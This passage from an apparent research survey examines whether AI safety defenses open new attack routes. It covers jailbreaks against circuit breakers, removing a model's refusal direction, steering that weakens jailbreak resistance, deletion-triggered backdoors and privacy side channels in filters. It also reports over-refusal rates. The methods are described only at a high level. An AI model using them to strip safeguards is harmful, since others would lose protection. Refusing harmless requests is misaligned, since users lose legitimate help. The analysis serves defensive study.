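They also tried a version that only reads the internal states. A small classifier watches them while the model writes and replaces the answer with a refusal if it detects harm. On five of the tests, this cut the average attack success rate on Llama 3 from 32.6% to 6.8%, while circuit breakers cut it to 3.1%. The attackers didn't know about the classifier, so it would probably work less well against attackers who did. But because it leaves the model unchanged, it can't introduce new weaknesses into the model's internal states.

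### Conversations with several messages

Zou and colleagues designed circuit breakers for single-message attacks, so a jailbreak that takes several messages is a non-target attack. Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, hired experienced testers to attempt such jailbreaks on four defended versions of Llama-3-8B. The testers had 240 harmful requests and could chat with each model but not see inside it. Up to three people worked on each request, and each person had at most 30 minutes. Human reviewers and a language model checked the results.

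| Defense | At least one automated attack worked | Human testers |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | 8.3% | 51.7% |
| Cygnet | 0.0% | 70.4% |
| Latent adversarial training | 10.0% | 75.4% |
| DeRTa | 68.3% | 87.9% |

Cygnet is a closed model that combines circuit breakers with other controls on internal states. Its automated result comes from Zou and colleagues' own tests. DeRTa trains a model to refuse partway through an answer as well as at the start.

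The paper's headline figure of more than 70% therefore doesn't apply to plain circuit breakers, which held up best of the four defenses against human attackers. More importantly, the testers never attacked Llama 3 without a defense, so their results show that the defenses fail against patient people, but not whether any defense made the model more vulnerable.

The gap between the two columns also can't measure the effect of extra messages alone. About 92% of the successful human attacks took more than one message, but the attackers also had time to adapt, colleagues who made second and third attempts, and a choice of settings for how random the model's answers were.

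One comparison in the table does hint at a regression. People broke plain circuit breakers on 124 of the 240 requests and Cygnet on 169, even though Cygnet resisted automated attacks better. Cygnet's additional controls may have made it easier for people to manipulate, but the group of testers also changed during the project and may have become more skilled. Cygnet's developers haven't released the model for others to examine, so the cause of the difference remains unclear.

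*A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues, 2025) provides the missing comparison with an undefended model, though for an automated attack. The researchers used Crescendo, which starts with innocent questions and moves gradually toward a harmful one, and tried it up to 20 times on each of ten harmful goals. It succeeded 64.2% of the time on plain Llama-3-8B and 54.2% of the time with circuit breakers. In this test, circuit breakers gave little or no protection against Crescendo, but they didn't make the model more vulnerable to it.

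The success rate did rise on one of the ten goals, from 52.9% to 62.5%, but these percentages match 9 successes out of 17 and 10 out of 16, a difference of one success. On another goal, circuit breakers cut the rate from 55.6% to 7.1%. A language model scored the attempts, and the researchers sometimes disagreed with its scores, which is another reason to be cautious about the results for individual goals.

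The human testers faced different requests, so the two studies' results aren't directly comparable. But an automated attack broke the undefended model 64% of the time, so skilled people would probably have broken it at least as often as they broke the model with circuit breakers.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also investigated why circuit breakers help so little here. They trained a classifier to distinguish the internal states of harmful answers from those of harmless ones, using the single-message examples from the circuit breaker training. It was right 99.9% of the time on new examples of the same kind. They then applied it to the final, harmful answer in each of five successful Crescendo conversations, varying how much of the earlier conversation the model could see.

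When more earlier messages were included, the classifier generally labeled less of the same answer as harmful. The first added message usually caused the biggest drop. Combining the conversation into one long message made almost no difference, so the context seems to matter more than its division into turns.

Circuit breakers respond to the internal states that appeared in their training. A gradual conversation can lead to the same harmful words through states that the training didn't cover. The researchers acknowledge that the classifier might be detecting some other difference between short and long conversations. The same pattern also appeared in the model without circuit breakers, so it isn't evidence that circuit breakers make such conversations more dangerous.

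Output grammars, the rules that force a model's answer into a fixed format, may be another gap in models' defenses. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report in *When Grammar Guides the Attack* that an attack using these grammars still works on many models despite defenses such as circuit breakers.

### The 100% result

An embedding attack requires access to the model's weights. It changes the numbers that represent words inside the model, the same numbers that continuous adversarial training changes, until the model complies. Zou and colleagues reported that, with circuit breakers, the attack succeeded 9.6% of the time on Llama 3 and 15.7% on Mistral. In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn and Geisler (2024) made a few simple changes to the attack and reached a 100% success rate on models with circuit breakers.

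The original paper claimed resistance to embedding attacks, so this is a failure against an attack the defense was meant to stop. The published attack success rates were low because the test was too weak. Schwinn and Geisler place this defense in a long series, going back to defenses for image classifiers, that looked strong until someone tested them properly.

An increase in vulnerability would also be nearly impossible to detect here, because the attack success rates had little room to rise. On the undefended models, the weaker version of the attack already succeeded 80.4% of the time against Llama 3 and 92.1% against Mistral.

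Zou and colleagues call the embedding attack unrealistically strong, and nobody can use it through an ordinary chat window. Its success is a problem mainly for developers who publish a model's weights and hope circuit breakers will prevent misuse.

### Over-refusal and gibberish

Circuit breakers make models refuse more harmless requests, but how many more depends on the type of request. On a sample of ordinary user conversations, Zou and colleagues measured a rise in Llama 3's refusal rate from 2.2% to 6.2%. In a separate test on OR-Bench, a set of harmless requests that contain alarming words or ideas, the refusal rate rose from 4% to 38.5%.

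Both numbers can be right, since few ordinary conversations come near a dangerous topic. But the second number affects how to interpret the jailbreak results. Any model can resist more attacks by refusing more requests that sound suspicious, so some of the improvement may come from a stricter cutoff rather than a better ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

The human testers similarly complained that certain words could make the model with circuit breakers produce gibberish, and that one such answer often ruined the rest of the conversation, even after they changed the subject.

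Attackers might exploit this by planting a phrase in a file that turns the model's answer into gibberish, which would stop it from reporting what else the file contains. Malware writers exploit refusals in AI scanners in a similar way. None of these tests tried such an attack, so this new weak point is plausible but not documented.

### Latent adversarial training and the refusal direction

In many chat models, refusal depends largely on a single direction in the internal states. Harmful requests tend to shift the states along this direction, which leads the model to refuse. Someone with the weights can estimate the direction by comparing the model's states on harmful and harmless requests, then remove the component along it from the states while the model runs. The model then stops refusing most harmful requests but keeps most of its other abilities.

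Latent adversarial training might be expected to help, because it prepares a model for interference with its internal states. Suppose *f* is the early part of the model, *g* is the rest, and L is the error on an input *x* with the desired output *y*. Adversarial training on embeddings looks for the small change δ that maximizes

L(*g*(*f*(*x* + δ)), *y*),

while latent adversarial training looks for the one that maximizes

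L(*g*(*f*(*x*) + δ), *y*).

The only difference is where the change occurs. Deeper states represent more abstract features of the text, so changing them may expose failures that no known prompt triggers.

Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, tested this on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. They compared the original with one version trained on changes to the embeddings and another trained on changes to an early internal layer. They removed a refusal direction from each model, gave it 520 harmful requests, and measured its resistance by counting how many it still refused.

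| Source of the removed direction | Original model | Embedding-trained | Latent-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model under attack | 20.4% | 38.1% | 16.9% |
| The original model | 20.4% | 24.0% | 25.8% |
| The latent-trained model | 10.8% | 13.7% | 16.9% |

Abbas and colleagues overstate the difference in the top row when they describe the model trained with latent adversarial training as notably worse than the original. The latent-trained model refused 88 times and the original 106 times. The 95% confidence intervals overlap, running from 13.7% to 20.1% for the latent-trained model and from 16.9% to 23.9% for the original. Overlap alone doesn't rule out a real difference, but the gap is 3.5 percentage points with a standard error of about 2.4, so chance could easily produce it.

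The embedding-trained model clearly did better than both, so latent training looks like the worse of the two methods against this attack, but that doesn't show that latent training made the model more vulnerable than it was before. The study also covers only one old model and one training run of each kind, with no control for the effect of further training in general.

The latent-trained model resisted the original model's direction somewhat better than the original did (25.8% against 20.4%). That would help against an attacker who reuses that direction, but an attacker with the latent-trained model's weights can compute a new one.

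The bottom row shows a clearer effect. Removing the direction taken from the latent-trained model cut the original model's refusals to 10.8%, about half of what remained after removing the original's own direction. An attacker can therefore use the defended model to attack the undefended one more effectively. As with the attack that compares an aligned model with its base, publishing both models creates a risk that publishing either alone would not. The added risk is modest, though, because removing the original's own direction already eliminates about four-fifths of its refusals.

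Abbas and colleagues attribute these results to how the models store refusal. The top two directions accounted for about 74% of the variation between harmful and harmless requests in the latent-trained model, compared with 54% in the original. A more concentrated representation should be easier to find and remove.

This explanation only partly fits. The first direction's share rose from 49% to 54%, while the second's rose from 5% to 20%. An attack that removes one direction should leave much of the second in place, which ought to make the latent-trained model more resistant. These data do show better transfer to other models, but the cause is still unclear.

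### More varied refusals as a possible remedy

If refusal is easy to remove because it lies along one direction, a developer could try to spread it over several. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, attributes this single direction to training data in which refusals tend to begin with the same few words, such as an apology. Because the openings are so similar, each example pushes the model's internal states in nearly the same direction.

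The paper measures this concentration with the stable rank, which is the sum of the squared entries in a table of numbers divided by the squared strength of the table's strongest direction. It equals 1 when all the rows lie along one direction and grows as they spread across more directions.

Take a table with a row for each of *N* training refusals and a column for each possible first word. Each row has a 1 in the column for its first word and zeros elsewhere, so the squared entries add up to *N*. The squared strength of the strongest direction equals *c*, the number of refusals that begin with the most common word. Hence

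stable rank = *N* / *c*.

If all 80 refusals in a dataset start with the same word, the stable rank is 1. If the refusals are split evenly among 16 first words, it is 16. The model's internal states won't spread out nearly this much, because other parts of the network also shape them. In the released model that Labunets studied, a one-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, the stable rank of the refusal states was only about 1 to 3.

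To test the idea, Labunets trained copies of the model to refuse the same 40 harmless chemistry questions, using refusals with 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different opening words. Training stopped when a copy first refused at least 60% of the questions, so that all the copies started from a similar refusal rate. Removing the refusal direction had less effect on copies whose refusals had more varied openings, and their internal states were also more spread out.

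This result is promising because the change takes few resources and the experiment varied little else. But the experiment used one very small model and harmless questions, and it removed only one direction at a time. An attacker who knew about the defense could try to remove several, which the paper leaves for later testing. Labunets doesn't expect varied refusals to be a complete defense.

In the same paper, Labunets compared successive versions of OLMo 2 from before and after refusal training. The version from before the training rarely refused anything, and removing a direction had almost no effect. So the attack becomes possible only once a developer adds refusals. Refusal training would technically create a new attack surface, but the attack mostly cancels the defense, leaving a model that behaves more like the one without refusal training.

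### Steering a model to refuse less

Activation steering changes an internal state *h* to *h* + α*v*, where *v* is the added vector and α sets the strength. Operators can use it to make a model refuse more, but they may also use it to make the model refuse less, especially after other defenses have made it too cautious. Steering a model to refuse less is meant to improve usability rather than defend against attacks, but it matters here because it changes a model whose safety training should stay intact.

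In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) tested whether steering leaves a model's refusal of harmful requests intact. They applied five steering methods to four open models with up to 8 billion parameters. One method computes the steering vector as the difference between the model's average states on examples of wanted and unwanted behavior, while others train a classifier or optimize the vector directly. The fifth finds the direction behind over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, and removes any part that overlaps with proper refusals. For a fair comparison, the other four methods also used examples of harmful requests that the model should still refuse.

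The researchers compared each method with the same model without steering. They used ordinary harmful requests, then combined 100 harmful requests with 25 jailbreak prompts to make 2,500 attempts. An automated classifier scored the safety of the answers from 0 to 1, with 1 as the safest. The changes below are ranges across the five methods.

| Model | Plain requests, unsteered | Change | Jailbreaks, unsteered | Change |
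|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 0.97 | −0.10 to +0.01 | 0.55 | −0.30 to −0.19 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.88 | −0.03 to +0.05 | 0.60 | −0.18 to −0.05 |
| Llama 3B | 0.95 | −0.08 to +0.01 | 0.92 | −0.15 to −0.08 |
| Gemma 2B | 0.92 | +0.04 | 0.60 | −0.16 to −0.10 |

Safety under jailbreaks fell in all 20 combinations of model and method. In the worst case, on Llama 8B, it fell from 0.55 to 0.25, a relative drop of 55%. Safety on plain harmful requests usually changed very little and sometimes improved. A developer who tested the steered model only on plain harmful requests would have missed the drop under jailbreaks.

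These are true regressions, because each comparison uses the same model, prompts and judge. They also appear across methods, so a single badly chosen vector is unlikely to be the cause.

Most of the methods reduced over-refusal as intended. The one with the worst jailbreak result raised Llama 8B's compliance with harmless but suspicious-sounding requests from 84% to 94% on one test set, and from 43% to 75% on a harder one. In general, the more a method reduced over-refusal, the more it weakened jailbreak resistance.

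However, refusing less doesn't fully explain the effect. On Llama 8B, one method reduced the model's compliance with the harder harmless requests by 21 percentage points and still lowered its safety under jailbreaks by 0.19.

Goyal and Daumé examined one model's internal states and found that a jailbreak prompt moves a harmful request close to the region where harmless requests lie. Steering increases compliance with requests in that region, so it also increases compliance with harmful requests that use a jailbreak prompt. Plain harmful requests lie elsewhere, which explains why the results on them stayed stable.

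The researchers found a similar pattern when they steered models to rely on a supplied document over their own conflicting knowledge. The models followed relevant documents better and stayed accurate without a document, but irrelevant or misleading text distracted them more easily. This steering is meant to protect against false answers. Similarly, in *SteeringSafety*, steering Llama-3.1-8B to stop contradicting its text partly jailbroke it.

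### Steering for other purposes

Even steering that has nothing to do with refusal can change how well jailbreaks work. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, built steering vectors for traits such as flattery, openness and willingness to coordinate with other AI systems. They applied the vectors to six models of 3 to 32 billion parameters and compared how often 100 harmful requests succeeded with and without steering. They tested the requests alone and with two simple jailbreak templates.

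Steering usually changed the attack success rate by less than 15 percentage points on plain requests, but often raised it by more than 30 points when combined with a jailbreak. Steering toward flattery or openness generally made attacks more successful, while steering toward coordination with other AI systems generally made them less successful, so a trait's name is a poor guide to its effect on safety.

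In the paper's most striking example, Qwen 14B complied with 4% of plain harmful requests. Steering it toward "self-awareness" raised this to 42%, and adding a simple jailbreak raised it to 80%. Only the rise from 4% to 42% shows the effect of steering alone, because the 80% figure also reflects the jailbreak.

The overlap between the steering vector and the refusal direction, measured by their cosine, better predicts the effect of steering. Steering weakens refusals when the vector points partly against the refusal direction and strengthens them when it points partly along it. Under one of the jailbreaks, this overlap explained at least 85% of the variation in the effect of steering in five of the six models, but almost none in the smallest, Qwen 3B.

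A small overlap with the refusal direction can have a large effect on attack success. For Qwen 32B, the fitted line implies that a vector whose cosine with that direction is −0.1 raises attack success by about 19 points more per unit of strength than a vector at a right angle to it. At 1.5, the highest strength tested, the difference is about 29 points. Larger Qwen models were more sensitive, but the exact slopes are uncertain because the published statistics imply only about nine vectors per model.

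Li, Fastowski and colleagues also removed the part of each vector that lay along the refusal direction. This consistently reduced the effect on jailbreaks, which is good evidence that the overlap causes at least some of that effect. But removing the overlap may not be enough to make steering safe. Goyal and Daumé tested one method with a similar correction, and it still lowered Llama 8B's safety under jailbreaks by 0.25, about as much as the methods without the correction.

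## Does unlearning open attacks that the original model did not allow?

Unlearning can make new attacks possible, and the clearest evidence concerns privacy. Someone who queries a model before and after a deletion can sometimes tell whose data the owner removed, even when an attack on the original model alone does no better than guessing. A malicious deletion request can also activate a hidden backdoor or damage knowledge that nobody asked the owner to remove. But most of this evidence comes from small models, and attackers often need unusual access.

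### Aims and methods

Developers use unlearning to honor deletion requests made under privacy laws such as the EU's GDPR, or to remove dangerous knowledge. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) distinguishes true forgetting from suppression, which only hides the knowledge.

Exact unlearning produces the model that the owner would have had without the deleted data. The simplest way is to retrain from scratch, which takes a lot of computation. A version called SISA reduces this by splitting the training data into parts, training a separate model on each part and combining their answers. A deletion then requires retraining only one of these models.

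Approximate unlearning adjusts the finished model instead. Gradient ascent, for example, runs ordinary training in reverse, raising the model's error on the data it should forget. NPO, mentioned earlier, trains the model away from its old answers in a more controlled way. Shafi K. P., Nocera and colleagues (2025) note in *How Secure Is Forgetting?* that some methods come with a mathematical guarantee that the resulting model can't be distinguished from one that never saw the data. Most practical methods rely on tests instead.

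Those tests can be too weak. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) found that unlearned language models keep the supposedly removed knowledge in their internal states, and people have recovered such knowledge with jailbreaks. The original model would have given the same knowledge more readily, so these are failures of unlearning rather than regressions.

### Identifying deleted records

*When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) develops an attack in which the attacker already has someone's record and wants to know whether the model's owner trained on it and later deleted it. The attacker sends the record to the original model and saves the model's confidence in each possible label. After the deletion, the attacker sends the record to the updated model and compares the two sets of confidence scores.

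These invented figures show why the comparison helps:

| Record | Confidence before | Confidence after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 95% | 70% | −25 points |
| Kept | 95% | 96% | +1 point |
| Never in the training data | 95% | 89% | −6 points |

With only the original model, the attacker can't tell the three records apart. After the deletion, the model's confidence in the deleted record drops sharply because the new model never trained on it. Real records overlap much more than these, so the attacker uses imitation models built from similar data to train a small classifier that recognizes the typical changes.

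Chen and colleagues trained models on 5,000 records each, then retrained them from scratch without one record. They measured the attack by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen deleted record above one that was never in the training data. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect attack gives 1.

| Data and model | Ordinary attack on the original | Attack using both models |
|---|---|---|
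| Income data, decision tree | 0.497 | 0.882 |
| Income data, small neural network | 0.503 | 0.506 |
| Location data, logistic regression | 0.490 | 0.983 |
| MNIST, small image network | 0.496 | 0.511 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet50 | 0.548 | 0.719 |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | 0.630 | 0.881 |

The original models were clearly safer in four of these six cases. In the other two, the attacker gained almost nothing from the comparison. Decision trees may be especially vulnerable because removing one record can change the tree's structure.

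More thorough deletion wouldn't prevent this leak. Retraining from scratch removes the record's influence completely, so someone who sees only the new model learns nothing from it about that record. But comparing its answers with the original model's can still reveal information about the record, because the original model contained a trace of it. Deletion therefore protects a person from attackers who arrive later but can expose them to anyone who saved the original model's answers.

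This access is realistic for some services. An insurer, for instance, could query a hospital's model with a patient's medical record before and after an update. But the insurer would need to already have the record, query the model before the deletion, and see the model's confidence, whereas most chatbot users see only text.

*Machine Unlearning* (2024), a survey, describes attacks that compare the original and unlearned models to reconstruct the deleted data, so an attacker doesn't always need to have the record in advance. If the aim of unlearning is to remove dangerous knowledge, though, the comparison adds little, because an attacker who can still query the original model can ask for that knowledge directly.

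### Identifying records that stay

A deletion can also expose people who never asked for one. Xue, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-View Inference Attack*, studied an attacker who asks for the deletion of 5% of a model's training data and then tries to identify the remaining records. The attack uses the change in confidence in the correct label:

Δ = confidence after − confidence before.

The model's confidence in kept records tends to stay stable because it has memorized them, while its confidence in unfamiliar records changes more. The attacker converts Δ to log[(1 + Δ)/(1 − Δ)], which turns the invented changes of +1 and −6 points into about 0.02 and −0.12. The attacker then uses imitation models to see how these values are distributed for kept and unfamiliar records, and picks the group in which the observed value is more likely.

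Xue and colleagues retrained image classifiers from scratch after the deletion and tested the attack on 1,000 images, half of which were training images that had not been deleted. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Images and model | Original alone | Unlearned alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ALLCNN | 82.2% | 83.3% | 91.4% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 84.2% | 85.8% | 93.9% |
| SVHN, ALLCNN | 68.7% | 69.6% | 82.2% |
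| SVHN, ResNet18 | 70.0% | 70.2% | 82.1% |

The results on SVHN, a set of house-number photos, are more convincing than those on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, retraining without 5% of the images cut ResNet18's accuracy on new images from 81.3% to 67.1%. The missing images alone are unlikely to explain such a large drop, so something else about the retraining may have made the comparison easier. On SVHN, accuracy fell by less than a percentage point, and the attack was still at least 12 points more accurate when it used both models than when it used only the original.

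It's less clear whether the deletion itself caused the gain. Any second model trained on the same kept images might help an attacker, so an ordinary update could create a similar risk. Retraining once without deleting anything would provide the missing control.

Xue and colleagues also describe the leak mathematically. Let M be a record's membership in the training data and I the mutual information, which measures how much an observation reduces uncertainty about M. The extra leakage is

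gain = I(M; both models' answers) − I(M; one model's answer).

They state that the gain is positive exactly when deletion changes the model's behavior differently on members and non-members. But their proof also requires the change to reveal something that the single answer didn't.

The scale of the deletion probably matters too. Chen and colleagues deleted only one record and found that the AUC for identifying the remaining records stayed below 0.6. Few people own 5% of a training set, but a model owner who processes many people's requests together could delete that much. Xue and colleagues argue that users would reasonably expect access to both the original and the unlearned model to check that a deletion worked.

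A more serious possibility is that the unlearned model leaks more than the original did, even to someone who never saw the original. *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (Fu, Naderloui and colleagues, 2026) reports this effect for five unlearning methods on three image datasets. In all 15 comparisons, a standard attack correctly identified a larger share of the kept images as training data after unlearning, with increases of 2.8 to 15.0 percentage points. Fu and colleagues suggest that the model fits the remaining records more closely once the deleted ones are gone.

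But these figures count only correct guesses about kept images. An attack that labeled every image a training image would score 100%, so the increase could partly reflect more false alarms. The paper also gives two different figures for some of the same retraining tests, such as 90.87% and 92.87% on CIFAR-10, though both are well above the original model's 80.27%. The tests by Xue and colleagues do count false alarms, and they found the unlearned model alone only 0.2 to 1.6 points easier to attack than the original. With 1,000 test images, chance could produce differences that small. The evidence that the unlearned model is easier to attack on its own is therefore much weaker than the evidence that comparing the two models helps an attacker.

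### Making the comparison less useful

Chen and colleagues tested several remedies. In one test, their attack on the location data had an AUC of 0.969. Showing only the model's highest confidence reduced the AUC only to 0.948, while smoothing the confidences reduced it to 0.610 and showing only the label reduced it to 0.546. Differential privacy, which limits each record's influence and adds noise during training, brought it close to 0.5.

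Hiding the confidence scores only partly solves the problem, because *Machine Unlearning* describes a later attack that needs only labels. Fu and colleagues also found that hiding the scores gave weak protection to a 70-million-parameter language model they had trained to sort text into five categories. Their attack classifies each record as deleted, kept or never used, so random guessing would be right a third of the time.

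| Remedy | Attack accuracy | Model accuracy on new text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.7% | 46.3% |
| Labels only | 66.3% | 46.3% |
| Dropout | 49.7% | 42.1% |
| Differential privacy, weaker setting | 34.1% | 31.2% |

Dropout switches off randomly chosen parts of the network during training, which reduces memorization. Labels alone revealed so much because the model was right on 99.2% of its training texts but fewer than half of the new ones, so a correct label was already a strong clue that a text came from the training data. Differential privacy stopped the attack but reduced the model's accuracy by a third, and Xue and colleagues report accuracy drops of 33% to 43% on images.

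Owners can also process deletions in groups. When Chen and colleagues deleted ten records at once instead of one, the AUC on the location data fell from 0.972 to 0.842. But people then have to wait longer for their data to be deleted.

The results for SISA conflict. Chen and colleagues recommended it because it weakened their attack, since each record affects only one of the combined models. But Fu and colleagues' attack was right 95.6% of the time after SISA on one image dataset, compared with 92.5% after full retraining. Their attack was also slightly more accurate after SISA on a second dataset, and about equally accurate on a third. Owners would need to test SISA on their own models before relying on it for protection.

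### Deletion requests that activate a backdoor

An attacker who supplies some of a model's training data can use a later deletion to activate a backdoor. *When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors* (Arazzi, Nocera and Vinod P., 2025) describes an attack in which the poisoned data initially creates only a weak backdoor, which is hard to detect. The attacker then asks the owner to delete ordinary, unpoisoned records, so the owner finds nothing wrong when inspecting the request. Deleting those records makes the backdoor much more effective.

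Arazzi and colleagues tested this attack on four image datasets and report a success rate more than 32% higher than that of an earlier attack of the same type. That figure compares two attacks, so it doesn't measure how much the deletion helped. They also report that their attack got past existing defenses.

The model was safer before the deletion, when the backdoor was still weak. But an attacker who can poison the training data could also plant an ordinary backdoor that needs no deletion. Unlearning mainly lets the attacker keep the backdoor weak while the owner tests the model. Testing for backdoors only before release would miss this attack, so owners should also test after each deletion.

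An attacker could plausibly get the required access to a model trained on public contributions if the owner also honors contributors' deletion requests. This is much less plausible when a company controls its own data. Unlearning can also help against backdoors, and several of the studies reviewed by Shafi K. P. and colleagues use it to remove them.

### Deletion requests that damage other knowledge

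A deletion request can do harm without any poisoned data. *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied requests to remove entities, such as people, brands or groups, from a language model. Models can represent apparently unrelated entities in similar ways internally, so removing one may damage what the model can say about another. An attacker can exploit this by requesting the deletion of entities whose representations overlap with a target's, without ever mentioning the target.

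The researchers tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen with gradient ascent and NPO. The targets came from general facts, medicine and social groups, making 12 combinations of model, method and topic. A second language model scored the answers to three simple questions about each entity, from 0 (wrong) to 1 (right). As a control, the researchers requested the same number of randomly chosen deletions.

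| Request | Average drop for the target | Average drop for unrelated entities |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen to overlap with the target | 0.331 | 0.082 |
| Random, same size | 0.052 | 0.027 |

The score fell most for social groups on Llama, from 0.850 to 0.281. The damaged model described some familiar subjects as video games or films, and it answered one question about Nintendo by repeating a single word.

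This is good evidence that the choice of deletions matters, not just their number. But the control didn't match how thoroughly the model forgot the requested entities, which could explain some of the difference. The unlearning methods were also imprecise. In 8 of the 12 combinations, the target's score fell by more than the scores of the entities the owner was trying to remove.

Unlearning less intensely doesn't solve the problem, because an owner who unlearns gently enough to spare the target will hardly remove anything. In a separate test on Llama, one round of gradient ascent lowered the target's score by 0.066 and the requested entities' scores by 0.033. After eight rounds, the drops were 0.855 and 0.800.

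The attacker doesn't need the model's weights. Li and colleagues also chose deletions by studying other Qwen models, then submitted them for the 7-billion-parameter one. When they used a 3-billion-parameter model to choose the deletions, the target's score fell by 0.090 to 0.168. When they used a 14-billion-parameter model, the damage was sometimes greater than with direct access to the target.

A bigger obstacle is getting the owner to accept the requests. The attack assumes that an outsider can ask for the removal of many different entities and that the owner changes the model's weights each time. If people can request only the removal of their own data, an attacker has far fewer deletions to choose from. Li and colleagues warn that ordinary users could cause the same damage by accident, but the results for random requests suggest such damage would usually be small.

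An owner who accepts such requests creates a new attack surface, because outsiders otherwise have no comparable way to change the model. The attack mostly causes wrong answers, but it could also weaken safety behavior. In one example, the original Llama declined to help a spammer describe Nintendo as a medical technology company, but the damaged model complied. This was a single run, so it is only weak evidence.

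Li and colleagues propose a remedy, SAUP. Before a deletion, the model's owner checks which entities on a protected list overlap with the request. Afterwards, the owner retrains the model on the affected protected entities while trying to keep the requested ones suppressed. On Llama unlearned with gradient ascent, this raised the score for social groups from 0.281 to 0.781.

However, the repair can undo some of the deletion. In the worst case, NPO had lowered the requested entities' score from 0.830 to 0.294, and SAUP raised it to 0.585, reversing more than half of the drop. A person who asked for that deletion might reasonably say that the owner hadn't carried it out. The check was also certain to flag every attacked target in this test, because it used the same measure of overlap as the attacker. An attacker who found targets in some other way might evade the check.

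Asking the model questions after the deletion is another way to look for damage. With one question per entity, this did not flag 25% to 35% of the targets that the overlap check had marked as vulnerable. Some of those targets may have been unharmed, since overlap doesn't prove damage.

### Damage close to the deleted data

Unlearning can also unintentionally damage related knowledge. Ha, Park and Yoon (2026), in *Unlearning's Blind Spots*, studied image classifiers that had to forget a whole class, such as one person's face. Many unlearning methods kept average accuracy on the remaining classes high, but this average hid a larger drop on the images that most resembled the forgotten class.

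To measure the problem, Ha and colleagues slightly alter images from the forgotten class so that they lie near the boundary with other classes. They take the original model's probabilities, remove the forgotten class and rescale the rest to add up to 100%. The measure is

OU@ε = average of D(rescaled original probabilities ‖ unlearned probabilities),

where ε limits the size of the alteration and D measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are.

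Suppose the original model gives an altered image a 60% probability of being a cat, 30% a dog and 10% a fox, and the owner wants it to forget cats. With cats removed, the remaining probabilities rescale to 75% for dog and 25% for fox. If the unlearned model gives the same probabilities, it has lost nothing else. If it gives 40% for dog and 60% for fox, it has also lost some of its ability to tell dogs from foxes, and D is about 0.25 when measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common choice. The test doesn't require the kept data, which the owner may no longer have.

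Their remedy, Spotter, penalizes such changes during unlearning. It also scatters the model's internal representations of the forgotten class, to stop people from restoring the class with a few example images. Ha and colleagues report that Spotter did better than earlier methods on several image datasets, including one of faces. Another method, *SAUL* (2026), stops pushing the model to forget once it meets a set criterion, but too aggressive a criterion can still remove related knowledge.

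This kind of damage mostly makes a model less useful. It becomes a security problem if an attacker can choose what the owner deletes, as in the attack on language models, or if someone can benefit from the model's errors on similar inputs. For example, deleting one person's data from a face-recognition system could make it more likely to misidentify people who look like that person.

### Unlearning refusals

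Unlearning can also weaken a model's refusals on subjects other than the intended one. In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025) used NPO to make two 7-billion-parameter models stop refusing one kind of request, as a developer might do for a specialized product. The table shows Mistral's refusal rates after it unlearned refusals about safety.

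| Subject | Original | After unlearning | After ordinary fine-tuning | Unlearning with extra refusal examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety (the target) | 94.0% | 36.6% | 25.8% | 40.9% |
| Cybersecurity | 67.0% | 10.0% | 17.0% | 69.5% |
| Bias | 96.5% | 39.5% | 45.0% | 56.5% |
| Privacy | 28.0% | 9.5% | 17.0% | 18.0% |

The original model was much safer than the unlearned one on subjects that nobody meant to change, and an attacker could exploit this with only chat access. But this experiment removed a safeguard on purpose, so it doesn't show that removing dangerous knowledge weakens refusals. Ordinary fine-tuning on compliant answers had similar side effects, which suggests that they aren't specific to unlearning. The term "emergent misalignment" in the paper's title also overstates the findings, because the study measured refusals and not whether the models had developed harmful aims.

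Tests that used unlearning for protection are more relevant here. In the ones described earlier, NPO made a small Llama model more likely to follow harmful instructions, and a version of Mistral trained with Safe Unlearning revealed more email addresses.

Mushtaq and colleagues tried to fix this by adding examples of proper refusals on the other subjects during unlearning. This fully restored refusals about cybersecurity but only partly restored those about bias and privacy, as the last column shows. They also found that the damage tended to spread to subjects that the original model's early layers represented similarly to the unlearned one. On Mistral, safety overlapped with all the other subjects, while cybersecurity overlapped mainly with safety. Unlearning refusals about cybersecurity therefore did less damage elsewhere, although refusals about safety still fell from 94% to 64%.

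## Can filters leak the information they are meant to protect?

Filters can leak secret data if their decisions depend on it and outsiders can see those decisions. In tests, attackers have inferred private information, sometimes with almost perfect accuracy, from filters that block memorized text, remove duplicate training records or compare different users' queries. But the strongest results come from small models or simulated systems, and some of the attacks work only if the attacker can add records to the training data. Safety classifiers that keep learning from user traffic have a related weakness, because attackers can corrupt what they learn.

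Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues (2023), in *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems*, call this kind of leak a privacy side channel. In computer security, a side channel reveals a secret through something other than the main output, such as an error message or the time a calculation takes, and it can do so even if the encryption is sound. Similarly, a filter can leak training data that the model itself protects well, so testing the model alone would miss the problem.

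### One passage, two possible training sets

Language models sometimes repeat passages from their training data. To prevent this, a developer can store every short sequence of words from that data and block any output that contains one.

Suppose an attacker has a particular passage and wants to know whether the model trained on it. The attacker gives the model a prompt that would normally lead it to write the passage. There are two possibilities:

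| | Passage is in the training data | Passage is not in the training data |
|---|---|---|
| What the model would write | The passage | The passage |
| What the filter does | Blocks it | Nothing |
| What the attacker sees | Different text | The passage |

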